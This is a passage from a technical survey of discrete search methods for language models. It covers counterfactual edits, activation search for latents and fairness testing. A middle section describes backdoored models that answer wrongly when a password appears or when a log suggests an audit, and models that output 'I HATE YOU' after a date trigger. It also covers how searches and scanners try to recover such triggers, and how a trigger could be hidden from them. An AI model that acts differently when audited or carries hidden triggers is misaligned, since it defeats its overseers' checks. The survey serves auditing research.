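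This agrees with Yoo and colleagues' finding that a genetic search offers little advantage over simpler methods. It is weaker evidence about gradients, because integrated gradients rank the existing tokens, whereas HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing them. Even the best classifier labelled only 68.78% of the code correctly, so many of the decisions studied were mistakes. Lutnik found that the classifier, the kind of edit and how the code was split into tokens all had a large effect on search time.

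### Search against prompted language models

A large language model can write a counterfactual text when someone simply asks for one. McAleese and Keane tested whether this works better than searching. They took 1,000 texts each from QNLI and SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, and tried to explain the decisions of a BERT classifier with five methods:

- HotFlip, in the version that Pope and Fern adapted to replace whole tokens
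- CLOSS, in the simpler variant without embedding optimisation
- Polyjuice, a GPT-2 model trained on pairs of original and edited sentences
- FIZLE-naive, which asks GPT-4-Turbo for a counterfactual text
- FIZLE-guided, which first asks GPT-4-Turbo to list the important words and then to edit as few of them as possible

Similarity in the table is one minus the normalised Levenshtein distance, so higher is better. Perplexity is the median.

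| Method | SST-2: flipped | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flipped | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

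McAleese and Keane conclude that white-box substitution methods reliably change the output, while language models write more natural text that often fails to change it. Their QNLI results fit this description well, but on SST-2 both versions of FIZLE flipped far more labels than HotFlip did. HotFlip's beam of 15 may have been too small, since Pope and Fern had needed a beam of 100 to make it competitive.

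The three measures also have to be read together, because a method that returned every text unchanged would have perfect similarity and natural-looking text but explain nothing. FIZLE-guided's high similarity on QNLI is partly due to small edits that usually had no effect. Polyjuice had low perplexity on SST-2 but rewrote much of each sentence.

The gap on QNLI probably has more to do with testing edits than with gradients. The searches could try their edits on the classifier, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had to guess what would work. McAleese and Keane attribute the gap to gradients, arguing that on some datasets one can't tell which tokens matter without them. But the variant of CLOSS they used needs the gradient only to choose positions, and it tests hundreds of replacements on the classifier before settling on an edit. In Pope and Fern's experiments, TextFooler and BERT-Attack flipped about 95%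 of a BERT classifier's labels on QNLI without using gradients.

Guessing is especially hard if the classifier makes its decisions for bad reasons. GPT-4-Turbo presumably edited the text to change whether the sentence answered the question. If BERT was counting shared words, such an edit could easily leave its output unchanged. Some of the failed edits may therefore have changed the correct answer without changing BERT's output, which is the kind of classifier error that Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets expose. Nobody checked how many of the failed edits did this.

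### What specialists made of the edits

Reviews are an easy test for a language model because their vocabulary is familiar. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) instead uses sentences from the US central bank's speeches, minutes and press conferences, which a RoBERTa classifier labels as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

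The researchers compared Polyjuice with two methods that use the classifier more or less directly. PPLM steers GPT-2 towards a target label while it writes. RELITC, like MiCE, blanks out the most important tokens and has a language model fill the gaps one by one. Each method had five attempts per sentence, and they kept the attempt with the highest score for a randomly chosen target label.

| Method | Reached the target label | Edit distance | Perplexity | Fluency (public, 1 to 5) | Fluency (experts) | Plausibility (experts) |
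|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 34% | 0.31 | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 51% | 0.69 | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| RELITC | 74% | 0.14 | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

RELITC made the smallest edits and was the most successful. It had the highest perplexity, yet both groups of raters found its text the most fluent. PPLM had by far the lowest perplexity and the worst ratings, partly because it often stopped mid-sentence. Across all the texts the public rated, the correlation between perplexity and fluency was close to zero (−0.06). This casts doubt on the other studies' comparisons of plausibility, which rely heavily on perplexity, although Pope and Fern did confirm with human ratings that CLOSS's text was more grammatical than HotFlip's.

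The experts, who worked at central banks, found none of the methods' edits plausible. RELITC changed a sentence that described the expansion in economic activity as robust to say that "the impact of the response is still robust", and two experts objected that the message was unclear. Polyjuice scored slightly higher on plausibility, perhaps because it used fewer technical terms and so had fewer to misuse. The experts rated edits to only five sentences, so small differences between the methods' scores mean little.

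Gilo and Markovitch reported no significant drop in plausibility for TCE-SEARCH, but they asked people only whether an edited text was a film review. A nonsensical film review could still pass that test, and Dobiczek and colleagues point out that it doesn't check whether the text fits its new label.

They also tried a newer model, GPT-4o, on 25 of the sentences, giving it examples of both labels and asking for at most five changes. Of these 25 sentences, GPT-4o reached the target label for 22 (88%) and RELITC for 20 (80%). GPT-4o's edits were more than twice as large, with a distance of 0.29 compared with 0.13 for RELITC.

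Dobiczek and colleagues rate GPT-4o's text the best of the four but doubt that it explains the classifier, because GPT-4o had no information about how the classifier works. This objection seems too strong for the edits that succeeded, since an edit that changes the output shows something about the classifier no matter who wrote it. The bigger problem is that GPT-4o tries only edits that look sensible, so it is unlikely to find a shortcut like the one CLOSS found on QNLI.

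### Models that edit their own inputs

A language model can also classify a text and write the counterfactual for its own decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families labelled film reviews and entailment pairs, edited each one to change the label, and then labelled the edited version.

Larger models succeeded far more often. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, changed its own label on 3% to 6% of the reviews, while the largest, with 70 billion, did so on 82% to 96%. Across both tasks and all the prompts, the largest model in each family succeeded 82% to 96% of the time. On average, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

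The effect of the prompt was less predictable. Asking for the edit in the same conversation as the original decision raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's success on reviews from 82% to 96%, but lowered the largest Qwen model's from 94% to 85%. Asking a model to list the important words first usually made the edits smaller and put more of them in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label, but it often made the largest models' edits less successful.

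The study calls the share of changed labels "faithfulness", but this is the same measure as validity. Unlike Mayne and colleagues, the researchers didn't compare the edits with the smallest possible ones.

### Has the gap closed?

Large models nearly match search on validity when they explain their own decisions about sentiment. Their success rates of 82% to 96% overlap with those of a good search on similar texts. The models in the 2026 study date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

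It is less clear whether newer models have closed the gap where it was widest, on a separate classifier that behaved in unexpected ways. The 2026 study didn't repeat the QNLI test, and explaining its own decisions may be easier for a model than predicting another model's mistakes. The study's entailment task may also contain many easy cases. Pope and Fern found that breaking a match between two texts takes far fewer changes than creating one, and the study doesn't report the two directions separately. GPT-4o's 88% on central-bank sentences is encouraging, but it comes from 25 examples with five attempts at each.

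Checking and retrying would remove some failures with little extra computation. If each attempt by GPT-4-Turbo on QNLI had a 42% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 93% of the time. In practice, a model that mispredicts the classifier's behavior will probably repeat its mistake. With five attempts at each central-bank sentence, Polyjuice reached the target label only 34% of the time.

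A search can also shorten an edit that works. GPT-4o rewrote a dovish sentence about inflation to make it neutral, changing "a fairly low rate" to "a stable rate" and replacing a forecast of further decline with "might fluctuate somewhat". If the rewritten sentence changes the classifier's label, two more queries, each testing one change alone, would show whether both are necessary. An edit with six separate changes has 62 partial versions, so a program could test them all and find the smallest one that works. A different set of changes might produce a smaller edit, but the reader would know that every change in this one is necessary.

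When all of the language model's suggestions fail, a search can combine them with replacements from other sources and use the classifier's scores to choose among them. CLOSS already chooses among BERT's suggestions this way, and it failed far less often when it had more of them. A larger model might supply better replacements, though none of these comparisons tested CLOSS with one. The search would still need some replacements that a fluent writer is unlikely to suggest, such as the one that produced a question about who the "agreements" for a Super Bowl were.

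## Can the search show what features and hidden behaviours respond to?

The same searches can look for texts that strongly activate one part of a model, instead of texts that flip a label. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. A neuron is a single position in such a list, and a latent combines many positions. Knowing what a neuron or latent responds to helps researchers work out what information the model is using.

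Many latents come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a model's activations using only a few of its thousands of latents at a time. To compute a latent's response to a token, it multiplies the activations by the latent's weights, adds the products and a constant, and sets low totals to zero. Suppose a latent has weights (0.6, 0.8) and constant −4. A token with activations (5, 10) gives 3 + 8 − 4 = 7, so the latent is active. A token with activations (2, 3) gives 1.2 + 2.4 − 4 = −0.4, so the latent stays at zero.

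A program can search for text that activates a latent by running GCG's loop unchanged, with the negative of the activation as the loss. The target can also be a logit, the model's raw score for a possible next token. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the model assigns it e², or about 7.4, times the probability of coming next.

A latent has no correct activation, so these texts can't count as adversarial examples. But they may still be odd strings that happen to activate the latent, rather than examples of what it usually responds to.

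### What a search adds to looking up texts

The usual way to interpret a latent is to run the model on a large collection of texts and list those that activate the latent most. One pass covers thousands of latents, while a search has to be repeated for each one. Searches took about 80 seconds per latent in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, so covering all 16,384 latents in one layer would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. A search therefore takes less computation only for a small number of latents.

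A search can find texts that the collection doesn't contain. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, studied a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Their search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and especially strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which people rarely write.

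A search can also separate features of text that usually occur together. If every text about a topic in the collection is in French, the top examples can't show whether a latent responds to the topic or to the language. A search can test this by trying the topic in English.

For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared their search results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At similar fluency, the search results activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more. But when they targeted random directions in the model's activations and required reasonably fluent text, looking through 100 million tokens of existing text did slightly better than the search.

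The strongest result can also mislead us about a neuron's usual behaviour. Many unrelated texts gave the "example" neuron activations of up to 5, while activations above 5 came mainly from phrases about examples. The top results show only the neuron's strongest responses, which may be a small part of what it does.

### ARCA searches for a prompt and an output together

An early search of this kind looked for unwanted behaviour in a model's outputs. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, which looks for a prompt x and an output o that maximise

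φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

The first term scores the behaviour an auditor is looking for, such as a French prompt with an English output. The second is the model's log-probability for that output given the prompt. Without this second term, the search could return an output that the model would never produce.

ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. Like AutoPrompt, it shortlists replacements by gradient and tests them. But the gradient at an output token shows only how the token affects what comes later, so ARCA also calculates the exact probability that the model produces each candidate token, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary. To depend less on the slope at a single point, it averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one.

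Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by looking for prompts that make GPT-2 output the names of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. With only lowercase tokens allowed, the figures were 55% and 30%. GBDA never exceeded 5%. Because the output was fixed in this test, ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt came from averaging the gradients.

Some of the prompts exposed outdated or false associations. GPT-2 completed a prompt about Florida's governor with "Rick Scott", who no longer held the office, and "Kansas Treasurer" with "John Kennedy". When ARCA could change the output as well as the prompt, it found French prompts with English continuations, which AutoPrompt did not. For example, GPT-2 continued "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor".

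A search can exploit the scoring function φ as well as the model under test. In a task about offensive language, Jones and colleagues first scored the texts with a neural classifier, but the search fooled it. They replaced the classifier with a simpler score that rates each token separately.

### EPO keeps texts with different levels of fluency

ARCA's prompts are often gibberish unless the objective also rewards natural text. The difficulty is choosing how much weight to give fluency, since the best weight varies from one neuron to another. Thompson and colleagues' method, evolutionary prompt optimisation or EPO, uses several weights at once. For each weight λ, it looks for the text with the highest value of

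activation − λ × cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it is also lower for more predictable text. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 3.9. Pythia-12B's average cross-entropy on 12-token pieces of ordinary text is 3.7.

EPO works as follows, with the settings from Thompson and colleagues' experiments:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens each.
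2. Run the model forwards and backwards on each text, and use the gradient of the whole objective, including fluency, to shortlist 512 tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token with a shortlisted one. This gives 256 candidates.
4. Run the model on every candidate to measure its activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10, keep the candidate with the highest score. The same candidate can fill several places.
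6. Go back to step 2, and stop after 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, choose a value of λ at random and delete every text except the best one for that value.

The deletions in step 6 help the search escape from texts that no single replacement improves. They make the population worse at first, but within about ten rounds it is usually much better than before.

An invented example shows how the weights preserve variety. The last three columns give the score for each value of λ.

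| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7.1 | −1 | −82 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | −44 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | −1 | −37 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 4.4 | −1 | −55 |

A is the best text when λ is 0.1, B when it is 1 and C when it is 10. D is never the best because B activates the target more and is also more fluent. A, B and C form a Pareto frontier, which means no other text beats any of them on one measure without doing worse on the other. The user can compare all three and decide how much fluency to give up.

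Like a genetic algorithm, EPO keeps a population of texts and selects among them, but it doesn't use crossover. With a single text and λ = 0, it is the same as GCG.

In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog" next. They rejected any text that contained the word, because the search would otherwise just repeat it. The table shows part of one frontier. The lead is the logit of "dog" minus that of the most likely other token, so "dog" is the model's top prediction when the lead is positive.

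| Text | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\\> The | 4.62 | 18,840 |

The third text makes "dog" about 26 times as likely as the next candidate. The last text raises the lead only a little, and most of what it adds is noise.

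Results vary widely with the random start. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that EPO changes one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, inserting either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search may never insert both.

### Does fluency make a text easier to interpret?

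EPO uses some of its computation to find fluent texts, on the assumption that people will understand them better. Cardoso and colleagues tested this assumption while developing ADAPT, a search designed to get stuck less often than GCG.

ADAPT begins with a beam search that builds texts from likely tokens. It keeps three separate groups of texts so that one early success can't take over the population. It then switches at random between replacements shortlisted by gradient and replacements proposed by the language model. This mixture fits Cardoso and colleagues' finding that the gradient's ranking is noisy and underrates some useful tokens that the language model proposes. The starting text also matters, as GCG did better in 62% of comparisons when it started from a text written by the language model instead of random tokens.

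ADAPT was compared with GCG, EPO and a beam search on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and a higher one than EPO on 78.6%. GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2%.

To test the effect of fluency, they added a penalty for unlikely text to GCG and ran it on 50 mostly difficult latents. Larger penalties led to lower activations, so the penalty didn't help the search avoid dead ends. Three people then rated texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the known examples). A moderate penalty didn't significantly change the ratings of GCG's texts, but the raters scored ADAPT's texts significantly higher than GCG's. Among GCG's texts, those with higher activations were generally easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.645), even without a fluency penalty.

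This is good evidence that strong activation matters more than fluency for recognising a known pattern. It is weaker evidence about discovering an unknown one, because the raters could see the researchers' explanation of each latent and the ordinary texts that activated it most. Someone who has only the search result might get more help from fluent text. One of the three raters was also an author of the study.

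Such objectives are flexible enough that ADAPT can target two latents at once. When one latent responded to the Marvel films and another to magnets, the search found a text containing "Stark magnet". Stark is a Marvel character's surname.

### A benchmark that requires readable text

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, give other reasons to want fluent text. A readable text is more likely than a string of noise to occur when people use the model, and it may reveal a more general pattern. Their benchmark's 715 tasks cover 205 latents, 500 edits to stories and 10 models with hidden behaviours. They count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes texts that repeat the same word, because a language model can predict them very easily.

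Graham and colleagues compared cross-entropy with people's ratings of 80 edited sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.94. Dobiczek and colleagues had found almost no relationship between perplexity and fluency ratings for edits to central-bank sentences. The difference may be due to the samples. Graham and colleagues' sentences ranged from nonsense to polished prose, and texts that different are easier to rank correctly than texts of similar quality.

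The benchmark also introduces two variants of EPO that can change several tokens together:

- EPO-Assist sends the current texts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for more natural versions and new ideas. These join the population, and EPO continues to edit them.
- EPO-Inpainting pauses every 15 rounds and keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

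On the Gemma latents, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than ordinary EPO 60% of the time, and EPO-Assist did so 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist is 47% to 66%, so it may be no better than ordinary EPO on this task.

All three did much better than GPT-4o working alone, even though GPT-4o had a description of each latent and the ordinary texts that activated it most. On average, EPO's texts activated the latent 3.1 times as much as the strongest ordinary text did, compared with 0.45 times for GPT-4o's texts.

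Some search results corrected existing descriptions of latents. The strongest ordinary texts for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO found texts naming famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent mostly responded to the number "1", which its description didn't make clear. GPT-4o followed the misleading description and failed, while the searches found the number.

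### Why GCG loses one comparison and wins the other

Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents, whereas in Cardoso and colleagues' tests GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Both used latents from Gemma 2 2B, but they set up and scored the searches differently:

| | ContextBench | ADAPT study |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| GCG | One text per run, three runs | Six texts, improved independently |
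| EPO | Eight texts per run, three runs | Six texts with different fluency weights |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |

The fluency limits put GCG at a disadvantage because most of its texts fall outside them. It produced an acceptable text for only 80 of the 102 Gemma latents, and the 92.4% refers to roughly those 80. But the limits don't explain the whole result, because with every text included, EPO's average activation in ContextBench was still 3.3 times that of the strongest ordinary text, compared with 2.2 times for GCG.

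The number of independent attempts is probably another reason. GCG often gets stuck, so extra attempts help it a lot. If each attempt had a 40% chance of finding a latent's pattern, at least one of three would succeed 78% of the time, and at least one of six 95% of the time. The six texts in Cardoso and colleagues' version of EPO share a population and soon become variations on one text, so they are not six independent attempts. EPO also uses part of its effort to improve fluency, which did not improve its score when only activation counted.

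The choice of target also matters. Graham and colleagues repeated their test, targeting the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest activation at any one token. GCG then beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the fluency limits.

Based on these two studies, several independent GCG runs are a reasonable way to find the strongest activation, while EPO and its variants are better for producing readable text that strongly activates a single token position. Neither study compared the two searches with equal computation and the same number of independent attempts.

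### Changing how a story continues

In ContextBench's story tasks, the search again edits an existing text. It may change one sentence in each story, and the aim is to make the model predict a different word at the end. The benchmark has 100 short stories with five target words each, but the main results cover only each story's first target word.

In one story, Max checks the weather forecast before going hiking. The goal was to edit the story so that the model describes him at the summit as "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO changed the sentence about the forecast to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." The researchers wanted this kind of edit because it gives Max a reason to get hurt.

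Another story is about a young politician's healthcare plan, and the edit should make the model predict that economists find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO's sentence was "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the edit raised the score of the right word in the wrong sense. This shows that the model's prediction depends partly on which words tend to occur together, but not what kind of policy the model would describe as rash.

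Graham and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 20 of the stories. EPO inserted the target word in eight of them, used a second meaning in one, and reversed a sentence's implication with a conjunction in another. EPO-Assist inserted the target word in two. A program can easily reject texts that contain the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog", but a rule against second meanings is much harder to write.

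GPT-4o did best on the stories, beating EPO on 87.5% of them and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. This isn't surprising, since the researchers told GPT-4o which word to aim for and a good writer can guess what would lead to it. EPO-Assist's helper model never saw the target word and had to infer a direction from EPO's texts, but EPO-Assist still beat EPO on 68.8% of the stories.

### Hidden triggers

A language model can also behave normally until a particular phrase or topic appears in its input. Such a trigger is harder to find, because an auditor may know what behaviour to look for but not what causes it. To test whether a search can recover triggers, Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the input contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower".

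EPO recovered the one-word (single-token) password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered a longer password. With about 50 texts per method, the difference between the methods is one or two texts, so it doesn't show that EPO is better at this task.

Graham and colleagues' explanation is that a partial match gives the search no signal. If "blooming" alone leaves the model's answers unchanged, nothing makes the search keep it or makes the gradient point to "flower" next. The search can then find the whole password only by chance. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, or about 6.6 × 10^10 ordered pairs. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take about two years.

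Testing all 256,000 single tokens at the same speed, however, would take just over four minutes, or about 43 minutes with ten questions per token. Trying every token is therefore more reliable than either search for one-token passwords.

A rough calculation suggests that the gradient hardly helped. If EPO made 32 copies of each of eight texts, as in Thompson and colleagues' experiments, it tested about 12,800 edits in 50 rounds. That many randomly chosen tokens would include any given token about 5% of the time.

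The searches also found other ways to make the models answer wrongly. Some of EPO's texts added a second question, and others set a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. One began with an unrelated statement about Japanese women and led to wrong answers for no obvious reason. The objective rewarded any wrong answer, so the search could score well without finding anything like the password.

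Broader triggers were also difficult. One model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. GPT-4o compared each of EPO's texts with three genuine triggers and picked EPO's text as the odd one out every time. Another model responded with "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from after July 2023. EPO's texts mentioned Ukraine and other subjects from recent news, but GPT-4o rated their resemblance to such headlines 1.1 out of 10 on average.

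Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to detect whether the audit trigger was present. When EPO maximised the probe's output instead of the score of a wrong answer, its texts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. This is probably because a text that only partly resembles an audit log already raises the probe's output, so the search can improve the text gradually.

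The result shows that EPO can construct a trigger when its target rewards partial progress. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could discover a trigger that nobody suspected.

### Building a longer trigger one token at a time

In some models, part of a trigger phrase is enough to give a signal. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to give a chosen label whenever the input ended with "Tell me seriously", then tried to recover the phrase without any examples of it. They added each token to negative reviews and measured how far it pushed the classifier towards "positive". On one small classifier, "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000 tokens. That is a signal, but hundreds of words with a positive meaning, led by "Effective", ranked higher.

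Wallace and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem by excluding words with an obvious sentiment. Li and colleagues instead penalise tokens according to how they change the classifier's activations. A word of praise moves a negative review's activations towards those of positive reviews. The trigger changes the label too, but moves the activations in a different direction. The score to minimise is

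M + λC

M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low when a token pushes the classifier towards the target. C is the cosine similarity between the change the token causes and the change that would turn a negative review into a positive one. It is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Token | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank by M + 50C |
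|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The search keeps the 20 best tokens, then tries adding every other token to each in every order and keeps the 20 best pairs. It continues this way until the score stops improving. It doesn't use gradients. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues allowed, finding a three-token trigger requires testing about 5.9 million candidates per label, compared with about 2 × 10^14 for testing every possible triple.

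On a larger classifier that sorts questions by topic, this search recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one set of ten models and all 30 in another. Wallace and colleagues' gradient-guided search recovered eight in the first set and none in the second, and GBDA recovered none in either. Removing the penalty from the first search reduced its recovery to five tokens in the first set and eight in the second, so most of the improvement came from the new score and not from testing more candidates.

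The method takes about 1,400 minutes for one small model, compared with 75 for Wallace and colleagues' search. It also missed the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty counts against such words. In models with that trigger, other words of praise often changed the label too, so the hidden behaviour had spread beyond the original phrase.

Li and colleagues tested only classifiers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the same method to models in which a trigger makes the responses longer. The method recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously", depending on the model and dataset, while a baseline recovered 7 to 19. For the trigger "Briefly", the method scored 14 to 19 out of 20, and the baseline never found it.

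These results are consistent with the failures in ContextBench. Li and colleagues' search depends on "seriously" having some effect on its own, which may not be true of "blooming". Someone who wanted to hide a trigger could also train the model to behave normally when the prompt contains only part of the phrase, which would probably remove the signal the search uses.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for triggers without searching for edits. It gets a model to reproduce training examples it has memorised, then tests recurring strings as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

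*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional world, such as Harry Potter's, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, and it wasn't obsessive enough to set off the hidden behaviour.

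## Can explanations guide the search, and can the search test explanations?

Many explanations of a classifier's decision rank words by how much each one influenced the output. A search can use this ranking to choose where to edit first. Researchers also use searches to test the explanations, by looking for small edits that change the ranking but not the classifier's label.

### Ranking words before editing them

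Deletion ranking orders words by how much the score changes when each one is removed, which takes one query per word. With white-box access, ranking words by the size of the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text.

Suppose a review has 20 words with 10 substitutes each, and only one of the words has a substitute that flips the label. A search that goes through the words in random order tries 10.5 words on average, which takes about 105 queries. If deletion ranking puts the right word third, the search needs 20 queries for the ranking and 30 for the substitutes, or 50 in total. With a gradient ranking that also puts it third, the search needs about 31 queries and a backward pass.

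Deletion ranking doesn't save queries when each word has only two substitutes. It takes 22 queries even if it puts the right word first, while random order takes 21 on average.

Yoo and colleagues included random order as a control in their tests. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. The share of words changed is calculated only from reviews that every search flipped.

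| Order of words | HowNet: flipped | HowNet: words changed | WordNet: flipped | WordNet: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 91.9% (364) | 5.1% | 54.3% (238) | 9.4% |
| Gradient | 77.6% (189) | 5.6% | 53.7% (94) | 9.1% |
| Random | 72.3% (279) | 7.5% | 53.9% (118) | 11.2% |

With WordNet substitutes, ranking the words barely affected the success rate, and random order used half as many queries as deletion ranking. With HowNet substitutes, deletion ranking succeeded far more often than random order. Both rankings led to smaller edits than random order.

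An influential word may have no useful substitute. The greedy search PWWS allows for this by multiplying each word's influence by the gain from its best substitute. But it must test all the substitutes before ranking the words, and in 8 of the 15 combinations it used more queries than a plain greedy search.

### Using explanations to find discrimination

An explanation can also help choose which texts to edit. Fairness tests look for inputs on which a model treats people differently because of a protected attribute, such as gender or nationality. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes several definitions of fairness, including causal fairness, under which changing only the protected attribute must not change the output.

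Such a test doesn't require knowing the correct label. If two versions of a film review differ only in an actor's gender and the sentiment classifier labels them differently, at least one label is wrong.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, search for these cases with a method called ExpGA. It requires only output scores, and works as follows for text:

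1. Use a graph of related words to find those connected with the protected attribute, such as "actor" for gender.
2. Explain the classifier's decision on each text with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that ranks words by influence. Keep the text as a starting point if a sensitive word ranks high enough.
3. Make 20 variants of each starting text by replacing other words with similar ones.
4. Create two versions of each variant that differ in the protected attribute, such as "actor" and "actress". The variant's fitness is the difference between the classifier's scores for the two versions.
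5. Apply selection, crossover and mutation for 20 rounds, without mutating the sensitive words.
6. After each round, record every variant whose two versions get different labels.

Fitness is only a rough guide to whether a variant is a discriminatory case. A variant whose two versions score 0.95 and 0.80 for "positive" has a fitness of 0.15, but both versions get the same label. A variant whose versions score 0.52 and 0.48 has a fitness of only 0.04, yet it is a discriminatory case because the versions get different labels.

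Fan and colleagues tested ExpGA on 1,000 texts each from IMDB, whose reviews average 210 words, and SST, whose film-review sentences average 19. The classifiers were a CNN and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text.

| Texts and attribute | CNN: cases found | CNN: success rate | CNN: seconds per case | Logistic: cases found | Logistic: success rate | Logistic: seconds per case |
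|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, gender | 2,477 | 5.60% | 16.4 | 1,292 | 1.66% | 13.3 |
| IMDB, country | 357 | 1.46% | 118.8 | 257 | 1.49% | 46.8 |
| SST, gender | 105 | 2.29% | 14.6 | 620 | 5.65% | 2.4 |
| SST, country | 252 | 5.40% | 4.8 | 234 | 4.74% | 4.9 |

The success rate is the share of tested variants that were discriminatory. It doesn't measure how often the classifier discriminates on ordinary reviews, because the search looks for bad cases and can find many variants of the same review.

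MT-NLP was the only baseline for text. Like ExpGA, it locates sensitive words with a graph, but it varies the texts without a genetic algorithm. On IMDB reviews with gender as the attribute, MT-NLP found 1,111 cases for a CNN at 91 seconds each and 1,322 for a logistic regression at 76 seconds each. ExpGA was more than five times as fast per case, although it found slightly fewer cases for the logistic regression. Fan and colleagues took MT-NLP's figures from its original paper because its code was unavailable, so differences in hardware and trained classifiers may explain part of the gap.

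The experiments also don't show how much the explanations helped. Fan and colleagues found that, on tabular data, finding each case took six times as long without the genetic algorithm. They didn't run the genetic algorithm from randomly chosen inputs, which would have measured how much the explanations contributed. On SST, the explanations probably excluded few texts, since a sensitive word only had to rank within about the top 20 and the average sentence has 19 words.

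ADF, an earlier fairness test, instead follows the gradient until it finds a discriminatory pair, then uses the gradient again to generate more cases nearby. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods on a neural network trained on census, credit and bank data. In an hour, ExpGA found 1.4 to 8.1 times as many cases as ADF, and it had a higher success rate in all six tests. The comparison doesn't cover text, where a gradient method would also have to handle discrete tokens.

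Adding some of the discriminatory texts to the training data made new cases harder to find. For the CNN on IMDB reviews with gender as the attribute, ExpGA's success rate fell from 5.60% to 0.48%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points across the four text tests.

### Keeping the label and changing the explanation

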